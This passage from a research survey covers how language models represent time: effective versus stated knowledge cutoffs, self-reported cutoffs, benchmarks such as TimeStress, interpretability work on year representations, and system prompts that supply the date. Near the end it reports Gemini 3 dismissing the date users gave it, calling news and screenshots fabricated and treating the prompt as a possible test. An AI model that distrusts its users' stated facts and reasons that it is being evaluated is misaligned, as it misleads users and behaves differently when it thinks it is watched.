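Pęzik and colleagues' leaderboard gives another reason to doubt that February 2023 marks a phase in Anthropic's training. Of its 44 models, 18 have a changepoint in that month, and they come from at least ten developers. One is a Mistral model released in December 2025. That many developers are unlikely to have finished a training phase at the same time. The questions may become harder from March 2023, or the developers may share a gap in their web data. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models on the list, show no drop at that point, so the later questions are still answerable.

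The leaderboard also has monthly averages, which show how differently knowledge can fade before a stated cutoff:

| Model and stated cutoff | 8 months before | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | Cutoff month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, January 2025 | 1.89 | 1.69 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, September 2024 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.86 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, August 2025 | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

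Each monthly value averages only about 30 questions, so small differences mean little, but large ones are still informative. Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge is nearly complete until two months before its stated cutoff, while Claude Opus 4.5's has mostly dropped off by six months before its own. Anthropic's August date probably marks the end of the model's training data rather than the point up to which its knowledge is reliable.

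### One model, several effective cutoffs

The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models a date and asked them, 20 times for each month, how an economic outcome had turned out. It defined the effective cutoff as the last month for which the recall rate exceeded 10%. Seven models passed a check against guessing and had an official cutoff. For five of them, the effective cutoff was three to eight months earlier than the official one. GPT-5.5, for example, had an effective cutoff of June 2025 and an official cutoff of December 2025. The two cutoffs matched for one model, and the effective cutoff was a month later for the other.

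Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, used more precise questions. They asked for monthly US figures such as inflation, month-end share prices and interest-rate decisions, with three or four possible answers each. They left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, since a correct answer would not show that the model remembered the month in question. They defined the end of a model's knowledge as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015 to 2020.

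GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching its stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge ended in mid-2021, ten quarters before Meta's stated cutoff of December 2023. Pęzik and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on news questions and found changepoints in February and September 2023. Jia measured a cutoff of exactly December 2023 for the closely related Llama 3.1 70B.

These results are compatible, because a model can learn from a few articles whether the economy was improving but may need many repetitions to remember a figure to one decimal place. A single stated cutoff month therefore cannot describe all these kinds of knowledge. The mid-2021 date is the least certain of the results, because Llama 3.3 got only 43% of the figures right over the whole period, and guessing would give about 27%.

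### What models report about themselves

Asking a model for its cutoff is easy but unreliable. Pęzik and colleagues found at least one changepoint in 34 models. The self-reported cutoff was earlier than the last changepoint for 21 of them and later for nine. Grok 4's self-reported cutoff was late 2023, though it could answer questions about most of 2024. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the self-reported cutoff was September 2021, compared with July 2024 according to OpenAI and September 2023 according to the test.

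The early dates probably come from the training corpus. Web text written before a model's release can't describe its finished training, but may contain a lot about older chatbots. Several other models give September 2021, the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, as their own. A developer can also supply the date through fine-tuning or in the instructions that precede a conversation. All four Meta models in the comparison gave exactly the date that Meta publishes, although their knowledge ended three to nine months earlier according to the test. Giving the developer's date correctly is therefore not evidence that a model can detect where its knowledge ends.

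Qian and colleagues tested such self-knowledge one fact at a time. For each figure, the model chose an answer together with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". GPT-5 chose "I know this value" for 38% of the figures. When it had to choose a value without either statement, it got 76% right, including 61% of those it had marked as unknown. Llama 3.3 made the opposite error and kept choosing "I know this value" for figures up to early 2023, seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

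The claims were still informative, since all four large models in the study were more accurate on the figures they claimed to know. But GPT-5's results show that a model can say "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly, so Claude Sonnet 4's many refusals in LLMLagBench do not prove that it lacked the knowledge.

### Old copies or little coverage

Cheng and colleagues attribute the lag to copies of older text. Zhao and colleagues suspect that people had not yet written much about the most recent events when the last crawl took place. The two causes are easy to confuse because both reduce the share of recent text. As in the Hornets example, pages about a recent event have been through fewer crawls, so fewer copies of them have accumulated. There may also be few such pages to begin with, because retrospectives and encyclopedia articles appear later. Perfect deduplication across snapshots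 would remove the extra copies of older text, but it would not add the missing pages about recent events. In shuffled training, recent text does not come last, so it gets no advantage from its position to offset either problem.

Which cause matters more probably depends on the question. Cheng and colleagues found that older versions of a Wikipedia article outnumber the new one. A TAQA question also has older answers, and a model may give one of them because it appears often in the training data or because the new answer appears rarely. Llama 2's preference for 2019 fits both explanations. A question about the victim of a shooting in December 2024 has no older answer for outdated pages to supply, so if a model cannot answer it, the more likely reason is a shortage of text about the event.

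Sparse coverage of the months before a cutoff does not always lead to a long decline in scores. Gemini 3 Pro did well on events from two months before its stated cutoff, perhaps because LLMLagBench selects widely reported stories. A growing shortage of text would make scores fall steadily, but Claude Sonnet 4's average rose from 0.65 on events from March to June 2024 to 1.10 on those from August to November. The choice of data and how readily the model answers must also affect the scores.

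Controlled training could separate the two causes. A developer could train one model on a corpus with all the accumulated copies and another on the same pages with each included once. Any lag that disappeared in the second model would be due to the copies. To test coverage, the developer could add later pages about the same events while keeping the number of older copies constant. The comparison of the two Pythia versions comes closest to this experiment, but removing duplicates from the Pile also removed the deliberate repetition of Wikipedia, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of accidental copies.

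With an open corpus, researchers could avoid training new models by counting, for each fact, how many separate pages give the new answer and how many copies give the old one. They could then compare facts that have the same number of pages giving the new answer but different numbers of old copies. Cheng and colleagues counted versions of whole articles, not individual facts, and did not relate the counts to models' answers.

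*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall, where the model gives an answer that used to be correct, from confabulation, where it makes one up. This distinction is only limited help in telling whether an error comes from old copies or a lack of coverage. Old copies should lead to stale answers, but so should a lack of coverage whenever an earlier answer exists.

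A model may also give an outdated answer even though it has learned the new one, as with the office-holders that Hossain and colleagues tested. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which replaced many place names in addresses. Most models that had learned about the changes still gave the old answer to a plain question, but gave the new one when the question mentioned the reform. Researchers therefore need to ask both ways to confirm that knowledge is missing before they look for the cause.

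## Whether models link facts to the years in which they held

Putting a date in a question can draw out an answer that a model would not otherwise give, as Hossain and colleagues found with questions about office-holders. This works only if the model has linked the fact to the period when it was true. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025) measures how exact that link is, using a dataset called TimeStress to test whether a model gives an answer a higher probability for dates when it was correct than for dates when it was not.

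### How TimeStress works

The facts come from Wikidata, and each has a start and an end date. Khodja and colleagues kept only facts with a single continuous period of more than three years that ended before 2021. This rule excludes James Borrego's time as Hornets coach, which ended in 2022, and Steve Clifford's, which was split into two stints. From the facts that qualified, they chose the most popular, measured by visits to the related Wikipedia articles, because a model can't date a fact it never learned. GPT-4o turned these facts into questions. The final dataset has 2,003 facts, and a manual check of 50 questions found one error.

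A date is correct if it lies entirely within the valid time and incorrect if it lies entirely outside. The year in which a fact began or ended is usually neither, so it doesn't count. The researchers put a date before the question and the answer after it, and multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. The model wins a comparison if

p(answer | correct date, question) > p(answer | incorrect date, question).

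The two sides of the comparison differ only in the date, so a model can win without naming the right person. If it gives the right answer a probability of 2% for a correct year and 1% for an incorrect one, it wins, even if it gives another name 60% both times.

The distance of a date from the valid time is

α = days between the midpoints of the date and the valid time / days in the valid time,

so correct dates have an α below 0.5. The tested dates go up to α = 5 in both directions. To vary precision, the researchers also test each year with a random month added, and then with a random day. An average fact has 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates at each level of precision, and the model has to compare every correct date with every incorrect one at the same level. The win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The stricter measure, robustness, counts a fact only if the model wins all of them.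 A model that ranked 85 dates at random would put the 11 correct ones on top about once in 21 trillion attempts.

### One king through the test

George VI was king of the United Kingdom from 11 December 1936 to 6 February 1952, a reign of 5,535 days with its midpoint in July 1944. The tested years extend five times that length, or almost 76 years, on either side of the midpoint, from about 1868 to 2020. The years from 1937 to 1951 count as correct, 1936 and 1952 are excluded, and all the others count as incorrect. One question in the dataset is who was king on 1 July 1892, three years before George VI was born. That date is 19,000 days from the midpoint, or 3.4 times the length of the reign (α = 3.4).

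Suppose a model gave these invented probabilities to the answer "George VI":

| Year in the question | Status | Probability of "George VI" |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | correct | 0.40 |
| 1937 | correct | 0.25 |
| 1953 | incorrect | 0.27 |
| 1892 | incorrect | 0.02 |

The model gets three of the four comparisons right and gets 1937 against 1953 wrong. With years alone, the full test has about 2,000 comparisons for this fact, and that one error would be enough to fail it.

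### Good on average, rarely perfect

Khodja and colleagues tested pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of nine open models, 18 in total, from the Mistral, OpenELM, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The models had between 450 million and 70 billion parameters. The five best of the 18 had win rates of 78 to 87%, and even the smallest models did better than chance. Averaged over all models, the probability of an answer was highest for the period when it was correct and fell gradually with distance from that period. The models had evidently learned roughly when most of these facts were true.

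Perfect scores were rare. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B did best, with perfect scores on 11% of facts, or 17% when only years counted. Most of the other models stayed below 3%. This standard is very demanding, since a person who thought George VI died in 1953 instead of 1952 would also fail.

But uncertainty about the exact start and end does not explain all the errors. Khodja and colleagues looked separately at facts on which a model was right in at least 95% of comparisons. Among these facts, 19% of the incorrect dates that still beat a correct one had an α of 1 or more, and 6% had an α of 3 or more. For George VI, an α of 3 means a date before 1899 or after 1989.

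Some of these distant errors may come from the questions. One question in the dataset, for example, is who was married to Linda Lee Cadwell in 1929, when neither she nor her later husband Bruce Lee had been born. No other name fits that year better, so "Bruce Lee" can remain the most likely answer whatever the date. This would also explain why models did better on questions with more alternative answers, a result that Khodja and colleagues found puzzling.

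The models were also inconsistent across levels of date precision. If George VI was king throughout 1945, he was king in July 1945, so adding the month should not change the answer. But when one of the five best models had a perfect score on a fact at one level, it failed at another level in 28% of cases. Explaining in the prompt how years, months and days relate reduced this only to 24%.

### Dating an event to the day

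Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024), in *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, reversed the task and had models find the date of a given event. They collected headlines about more than 8,000 events from 2018 to 2024, each with its exact day. One event is the launch of Threads, Meta's social network, on 5 July 2023. The test puts a phrase such as "It is 5 July, 2023." before the headline and computes the probability of the whole text. It first compares the seven years. If the right year has the highest probability, it compares the twelve months of that year, and then the days of the right month.

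Each column below counts only the events that passed the previous step, and the last gives the share of all events that a model dated exactly. The figures are for the better of two versions of each model:

| Model | Year | Month | Day | Exact date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.2% | 42.1% | 9.0% | 2.08% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 48.5% | 38.2% | 11.2% | 2.07% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.27% |
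| Random guessing | 14.3% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 0.04% |

The best model found the exact date about 50 times as often as guessing would, but still missed it for 98% of events.

Some of the difficulty comes from the test's design. The training data of Llama 3.2 ends in 2023, so the model cannot have learned about the events of 2024, which make up roughly a seventh of the total. The method also includes the probability of the date phrase itself, which favors dates that are common in the training data. In a trial with three small models, accuracy on the year ranged from 26.7 to 31.5% across the best-performing date formats. Rewording the headline could also change the result, even for large models.

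Instruction tuning lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on the year from 55% to 44%, whereas in TimeStress most instruction-tuned models did better than their pretrained versions. Herel and colleagues suspect that the tuning weakens recall of dates. The test format could also be responsible, because a date followed by a headline looks like ordinary web text, while TimeStress uses questions and answers.

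News headlines usually appear within a day or so of the event, so valid time and creation date almost coincide in this benchmark. A high score would not show which of the two the model had linked to the headline. TimeStress separates them better, since much of the web's text about George VI dates from decades after his death. Both studies used open models from 2024, so their percentages do not show how well current models would do.

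### Attention heads that respond to a year

These tests measure only what comes out of a model. To find out how a year in the prompt affects the answer, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, examined attention heads, the components that pass information from one token's position to another. They gave models prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" and switched off internal connections to see which ones mattered:

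effect of a connection = log p(right answer | intact model) − log p(right answer | connection off).

Keeping only the connections with a large effect leaves a small network, or circuit, for each fact and year. In Llama 2 7B, two attention heads appeared in almost every circuit for dated facts but in none for timeless ones, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads. They attend strongly to the year and the subject of the sentence, and also respond, though less strongly, to indirect dates such as the year of the Athens Olympics.

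An attention pattern is only correlational evidence, since a head could attend to the year without affecting the answer. Park and colleagues therefore intervened by setting the heads' output to zero. The table gives the average scores for right answers before and after:

| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
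| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The heads contribute to recall for a particular year, and removing them does no general damage. But removing them lowered Llama 2's score on dated facts by only about a seventh and Phi-3-mini's by about a quarter, so other parts of the model must also contribute to this recall. Park and colleagues found several "backup" heads that appear in a smaller share of the circuits.

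In a second intervention, the researchers recorded a head's output on prompts where the model was confident about a year's facts, and added it to a prompt where the model had confused the year. In one case this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the right president for that year. When they tried every head in the model, one of the two temporal heads corrected the most answers.

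### From Old English to Modern English

In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of historical time as a whole. They had models do the same tasks in the style of four eras, from Old to Modern, in English and in Chinese. Subtracting the modern era's average activations from an older era's gives a vector for the older era. When the researchers projected the activations onto a plane, the eras fell in chronological order along a smooth curve in both languages. This correlation shows that the activations differ systematically by era, but not that the model uses the curve.

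The intervention was to add an era's vector to the activations h while the model was answering a modern prompt:

h′ = h + λ × ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

with λ between 0.05 and 0.15, so that the added vector is 5 to 15% as long as the original activations. With the vector for Early Modern English, the model began to write "thou" and "hath". An and colleagues report that steering also limits the model's access to knowledge from after the chosen era. The vectors therefore do affect the output.

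These results, however, provide little evidence about the dates of single facts. Modern English runs from 1700 to the present in this scheme, so George VI and all the Hornets' coaches belong to the same era. Much of the difference between eras is also stylistic. An and colleagues tried to separate style from meaning by removing the main style-related directions from each vector, but they acknowledge that the two interact in more complicated ways. The similarity between the English and Chinese curves is based on only four eras in each language.

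### A date that can be decoded but is not used

Linear probes provide another kind of correlational evidence. In 2023 work cited by An and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models represent time linearly, so a simple probe can decode it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a date, but the model may not use it.

*When and How Long?* (2026) gives a clear example. It studied models that calculate the time between two calendar dates. A probe could decode the day of the year from the activations of one layer. It predicted the sine and cosine of the day's position in the year, which places 31 December next to 1 January. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers removed the probe's direction. For a direction w of length 1, this means replacing the activations h with

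h′ = h − (h · w) w,

which leaves everything else unchanged. The model's answers stayed the same.

The researchers then used a different method to find the part of the activations that controls the answer. They found four dimensions in the same layer, and removing them made performance collapse. The paper calls the angle between these dimensions and the probe's directions the readout-mediator angle, and it was no different from the angle between randomly chosen directions. The result held in two model families, at four sizes from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

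This is possible because a layer's activations consist of thousands of numbers, which can encode the same date in several forms. A trained probe uses whichever form predicts the date best, but the model's later layers may use a different one.

Other kinds of model also show gaps between what probes can decode and what affects the output. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing probe directions from a model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes had about as little effect as removing random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse in image models that count objects. Replacing some activations changed the answer, although probes could decode little about the count from them. But probes do sometimes find a direction that affects behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing one changed a language model's behaviour on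 18.1% of statements, compared with 0.7% for random features. Only an intervention can show whether a model uses the information a probe finds, so Park and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence than a probe for the year would be.

### Knowing the year without remembering the lesson

Even a perfect TimeStress score would not show that a model can tell when it learned something. A biography written in 2020 may say that George VI reigned from 1936 to 1952. A model can learn the whole valid time from that sentence at any point in its training. The KairosQA questions, which researchers use to test models trained on web crawls in chronological order, are also about valid time.

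A low score would not rule out a memory of training order either, because a model might retain some trace of having processed the biography late in training and still not know when the reign ended. Testing for such a trace requires facts whose wording gives no clue to when they appeared in training, as in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments with probes.

TimeStress also includes a year in every question. When a question doesn't include one, the answer depends on which year the model treats as the present.

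## What year a model takes it to be

A language model has no clock, so the year it treats as the present must come from its training or its prompt. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured that year both from the verbs a model uses and from the answer it gives when asked. In the fine-tuned models they examined, both results were within a year of the end of the training data. But the two results have different origins, and changing one tends to leave the other unchanged.

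### Reading the year from a verb

The first measure relies on English verbs. Somebody who writes "In 1960 there" after 1960 will continue with "was" or "were", and somebody who wrote it earlier would have continued with "will". The researchers gave a model these words for every year y from 1950 to 2050 and compared the probabilities of the next word. The tense year is the first one for which the past forms are less probable than the others:

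tense year = min { y : p_y(was) + p_y(were) < p_y(is) + p_y(are) + p_y(will) }.

The rule counts present and future forms together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". On average, the five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the probability in every model tested, so the rule leaves little of it out.

The second measure, the stated year, is the average of the most probable years a model gives in response to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models, which have had pretraining but no fine-tuning, often continue a question instead of answering it, so the researchers gave them unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is".

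Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shows how the tense rule works. After "In 2021 there", or the same phrase with any earlier year, the model gives "was" and "were" a higher probability than the present and future forms. At 2022 the present and future forms become more probable, so the tense year is 2022, although the training data runs to December 2023. A finer test adds a month after the year and puts the switch in April 2023.

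The researchers tested 13 base models in this way, including these six:

| Model | End of training data | Tense year | With months | Best fit by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW 7B | early 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 | June 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 | May 2019 |
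| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 | September 2018 |

Across all 13 models, the tense year missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, and the version with months missed it by 0.75. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues, in the last column, missed it by 2.71 years, but it is meant to find the effective cutoff for a source, not the end of the data. It was only six months off for the five oldest models but about four years off, on average, for the other eight. The tense year is the better guide to when a developer stopped collecting text, but it doesn't show how current a model's knowledge of any particular source is.

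OLMo 2 7B accounts for more than half of the total error in the version with months. That version gives January 2029, five years too late, although the model's plain tense year is off by only one. Without this model, the average error falls to less than five months. The study does not explain the outlier. The prompt may be a cause, because it puts the month after the year ("In 2023 March there"), an order that English writers seldom use. The rule also depends on the single point where the two probabilities cross, so if they stay close together for several years, a small change in either can move the result a long way.

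### Why the tense year tends to be early

Eight of the 13 models have a tense year before the year in which their data ends, and only one has a later one. Averaging undated text would produce such a lag. As an invented example, suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences that begin "In 2022 there". People wrote 25 of them before 2022, all in the future tense, and 35 after 2022, all in the past tense. They wrote the other 40 during 2022, and ten of those use the past tense for something earlier in the year. Past forms then make up only 45% of the total, so the tense year can be no later than 2022, even if the corpus runs to the end of 2023. Past forms outnumber the others only once people have written enough about 2022 in retrospect.

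The researchers checked the role of such frequencies directly in OLMo 2, whose training data is public. Ai2 pretrained it in two stages, first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller selection of higher-quality text. From a sample of each stage, the researchers made two tables of counts. One records how often each verb follows the exact words "In [year] there". The other records how often a year and a verb occur in the same sentence. Applying the tense rule to the counts gives a year without any language model:

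| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models' tense year and the counts moved in the same direction between the stages. The tense year was stable within each stage and hardly changed during later fine-tuning. The second-stage counts cover only that stage's text, yet they match models that had also trained on the much larger first stage. The later text therefore seems to have had more influence than its quantity would suggest. But the two stages also differ in content, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of training order.

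### Where the stated year comes from

After pretraining alone, the OLMo 2 models did not consistently give the same current year. The 1B model's average answer was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts, and its chosen year had a probability of only about 6%. In the second stage's data, the most frequent year in the phrase "In [year]" was 2010, so the stated year didn't follow the end of the data as the tense year did. After fine-tuning, both models gave 2023 every time, with average probabilities of 60% (1B) and 53% (7B). The most common year in the fine-tuning examples was also 2023.

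Fine-tuning could have had this effect by teaching the models to answer questions, or by showing them a particular year many times. To separate the two, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo 2 1B with altered data. In one version they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of them. The resulting model consistently gave 2021, but with a probability of only 19%, compared with 48% for a control model trained on the unaltered examples. This suggests that practice in answering questions made the answer consistent without moving it to 2023.

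In eight other versions, the researchers shifted the years in the examples forward or back by a fixed number. A model trained on examples shifted forward 200 years gave the current year as 2223. All eight models gave a year within one year of the target. Because their pretraining was identical, this is strong evidence that the fine-tuning data determines the stated year. It also means that a chatbot can state the right year without inferring anything about how old its knowledge is.

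### How the two years work inside the model

To find out how a year affects the verb, the researchers searched OLMo 2 7B for a direction in its activations that controls the tense. They took pairs of prompts with different years, such as one from the past and one from the future, and copied the value along that direction from one to the other:

h′ = h + ((h_s − h) · w) w.

Here h is the activations of the first prompt, h_s is those of the second, and w is a direction of length 1. If w carries the information that the model uses, the model should now complete the first prompt with the verb that fits the second prompt's year. This worked at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. A random direction gave the expected tense in only 14% of the pairs, the same share in which both years called for the same tense. In a model with random parameters, the search found nothing that worked.

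Unlike a probe, this experiment shows that the direction affects the output. But the direction isn't specific to dates in the early layers. In several of them, the researchers could copy the value from the number in a sum such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" and still get the expected tense more than 90% of the time. This stopped working in later layers, which suggests that the model separates years from other numbers only gradually. The researchers compare the process to recalling a fact about a person or place, with the year as the subject and the tense as its attribute.

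They found no such consistent pattern for the stated year. Using four wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", they switched off parts of the model at each token in turn and measured the effect on the first three digits of the answer. The parts that mattered varied with the wording. The first token was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is.

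The contrast suggests that the model handles the two years separately, but the researchers looked for a controlling direction only in the tense task, where the prompts were also much more alike. Switching off parts of the model may also have missed a shared component. Attempts to change the two years give firmer evidence that the model handles them separately.

### Trying to move the present

Most chatbots receive a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, comes before the conversation and is usually hidden from users. The researchers used a system prompt with the sentence "The current year is" followed by a target year, and tested every year from 1900 to 2250. For a version of OLMo 2 1B fine-tuned on such prompts, the year in the model's answer matched the target in 94.6% of cases, compared with about half for a version without this training.

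The tense year matched the target in only six of 351 cases (1.7%) with the practice and five (1.4%) without it. It always fell in the range from 2019 to 2030, so some of these matches may be coincidences.

The next table shows five of the targets. Each cell gives the stated year first and the tense year second. Besides the system prompt, it covers the models with shifted years in their fine-tuning data and two methods that directly change a small part of the model's parameters:

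| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning data | Edit for the stated year | Edit for the tense year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

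The edits show most clearly that the stated year and the tense year are separate. The edit for the stated year changed only the association between "The current year is" and a year. It moved the stated year to all eight targets, but the tense year stayed between 2020 and 2023. The edit for the tense year changed many associations between years and verbs. It moved the tense year to within six years of every target, but the stated year remained 2022 or 2023. Each edit also worked on wordings not used to make it, so its failure to affect the other year is not just a failure to generalise. Applying both edits to one model would be an obvious next experiment.

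Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that none of the methods moves both years together. Their fine-tuning results are more mixed. Shifting the examples forward by 18 years moved the tense year to 2040, one year short of the target, and shifting them by 35 years moved it to 2050. The tense year was 2020 for all four earlier targets, so shifts into the past had no such effect. This is possibly because pretraining data contains a huge number of sentences such as "In 2005 there was" and comparatively few about 2035. A modest amount of fine-tuning may overwrite the model's associations with future years but not those with past years.

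The researchers also tried the system prompt on larger and newer models. In Qwen3.5 27B, the stated year matched every target and the tense year matched 53.3% of them, the best result for tense. Qwen3.5 9B also stated every target correctly, but its tense year matched only 1.1%. Size alone does not explain the difference, since in Google's Gemma 3 family the tense year matched more often in the model with 4 billion parameters (39.9%) than in the one with 27 billion (25.6%). These rates count only exact matches, so a tense year that moved most of the way to the target counts as a failure. The study included none of the largest commercial models, and its results for tense vary too much between models to predict theirs.

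### Whether tense is a fair test

A base model's tense year is not good evidence of a belief about the present. Pretraining teaches a model to continue texts by unknown authors from unknown dates, and someone who began a sentence with "In 2024 there" in 2019 would have continued with "will". Even a model with perfect information about today's date should give "will" some probability, because the sentence could be old. A table of word counts, which has no beliefs, gives nearly the same tense year.

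Two of the researchers' own checks also suggest that the tense year is tied more to four-digit numbers than to a general sense of the present. In the first, they replaced the year with 29 descriptions of events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The past tense was the most probable continuation for every event, even those after the training data ended. This check has its own weaknesses, because the small OLMo 2 models may not have learned when the later events would take place, and sentences that begin this way are mostly about the past.

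In the second check, they asked for the most recent instance of each of 18 recurring events, such as the last host city of the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for only 4% of the prompts and an older answer for 81%. Yet the verbs the same models used implied that the present was 2023 or 2024. The two results should have agreed better if both came from a single belief about the date, although averaging over old text could also explain the outdated names.

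The tense switch holds up under rewording as long as the year comes before the verb. Six other sentence patterns gave a similar change from past to present and future forms. The researchers also tried 12 patterns with the verb first, comparing pairs such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and "The mood is celebratory in 2019". The probabilities of both versions rose towards the end of the training data and then fell sharply. The researchers count this as support for their measure, but it could simply reflect how rarely people mention future years.

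Tense is a fairer test for a chatbot that has just received the date. If the system prompt gives the year as 2058, a reply that puts 2041 in the future is wrong, however common that phrasing was in training. The 1B model with the practised system prompt would tend to make this error, because it stated 2058 correctly but had a tense year of 2030. The study did not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary replies. A more direct test would use questions whose answers depend on the date, such as how old someone born in 2000 is or whether a given election has taken place.

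### When the prompt gives the date and the model disputes it

Developers rely on the system prompt to tell their models the date. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web and mobile apps provide the current date at the start of every conversation, and the published prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 has a placeholder for it. These prompts do not apply when other companies use Claude in their own software, so those companies have to supply the date themselves. OpenAI seems to add the date even when developers use its models through the API. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right one, 15 August 2025. With an added system prompt telling it to speak French, GPT-5 gave the same date in French.

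A model can receive the date and still reject it. In April 2025, a user on Google's developer forum reported that Gemini 2.5 had attributed dates from that year to a faulty system clock. The user's post, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, quotes a note from the model describing 2025 as "far in the future".

The best-known case came that November. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the date was 17 November 2025. Karpathy wrote on X that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025 and kept inventing reasons" to suspect a trick. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that its search tool was off and that it dismissed news articles and screenshots as fabricated. Once it could search the web, it accepted the date and, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025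 and hilarity ensued*, apologized and said it was suffering from "temporal shock".

Other users found the same pattern in the reasoning that Gemini 3 produces before an answer. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports an example from a request to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the reasoning treated that date as part of a fictional scenario and GPT-5 as an invented model.

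The problem was still there in February 2026. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes several questions put to Gemini 3 Pro with web search available. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had treated the search results as suspicious because they came from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. On another question, it treated the date in its prompt as a sign of a test of how it handled invented information. The blogger found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer but produced much extra text about hypothetical worlds.

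These examples come from individual users, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. Gemini explicitly rejected the date in its reasoning, whereas in the tense experiment the tense year can lag behind even when a model states the new date without objection. Gemini 3 Pro's default of 2024 fits its stated cutoff of January 2025, since almost everything it had learned was from 2024 or earlier. But a cutoff alone can't explain the suspicion, because every chatbot is used after its training data ends, and a model could instead take unfamiliar news as a sign that time has passed. One reader's comment on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* proposes training models to expect that their knowledge will be months old and that search results will contain surprises.

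Knowing the date also doesn't tell a model what has happened since its training. Anthropic therefore stated in Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt that Donald Trump was the current US president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the model would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, partly because it had learned about his false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

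Anthropic still adds such notices for newer events. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, tells the model that Anthropic suspended access to two other Claude models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. It adds that these events came after the training data ended, and instructs the model to confirm them if asked and to search for anything newer.

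## Whether activations show when something was learned

Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a trace of training order by teaching a small model facts about people under invented names, one group of people after another. Linear probes on the model's activations could then distinguish names in the first group from names in the last with over 90% accuracy. The probes may be detecting something other than training order, because the activations also reflect how often the model has seen a name and whether it has seen it at all.

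### Six groups of people under invented names

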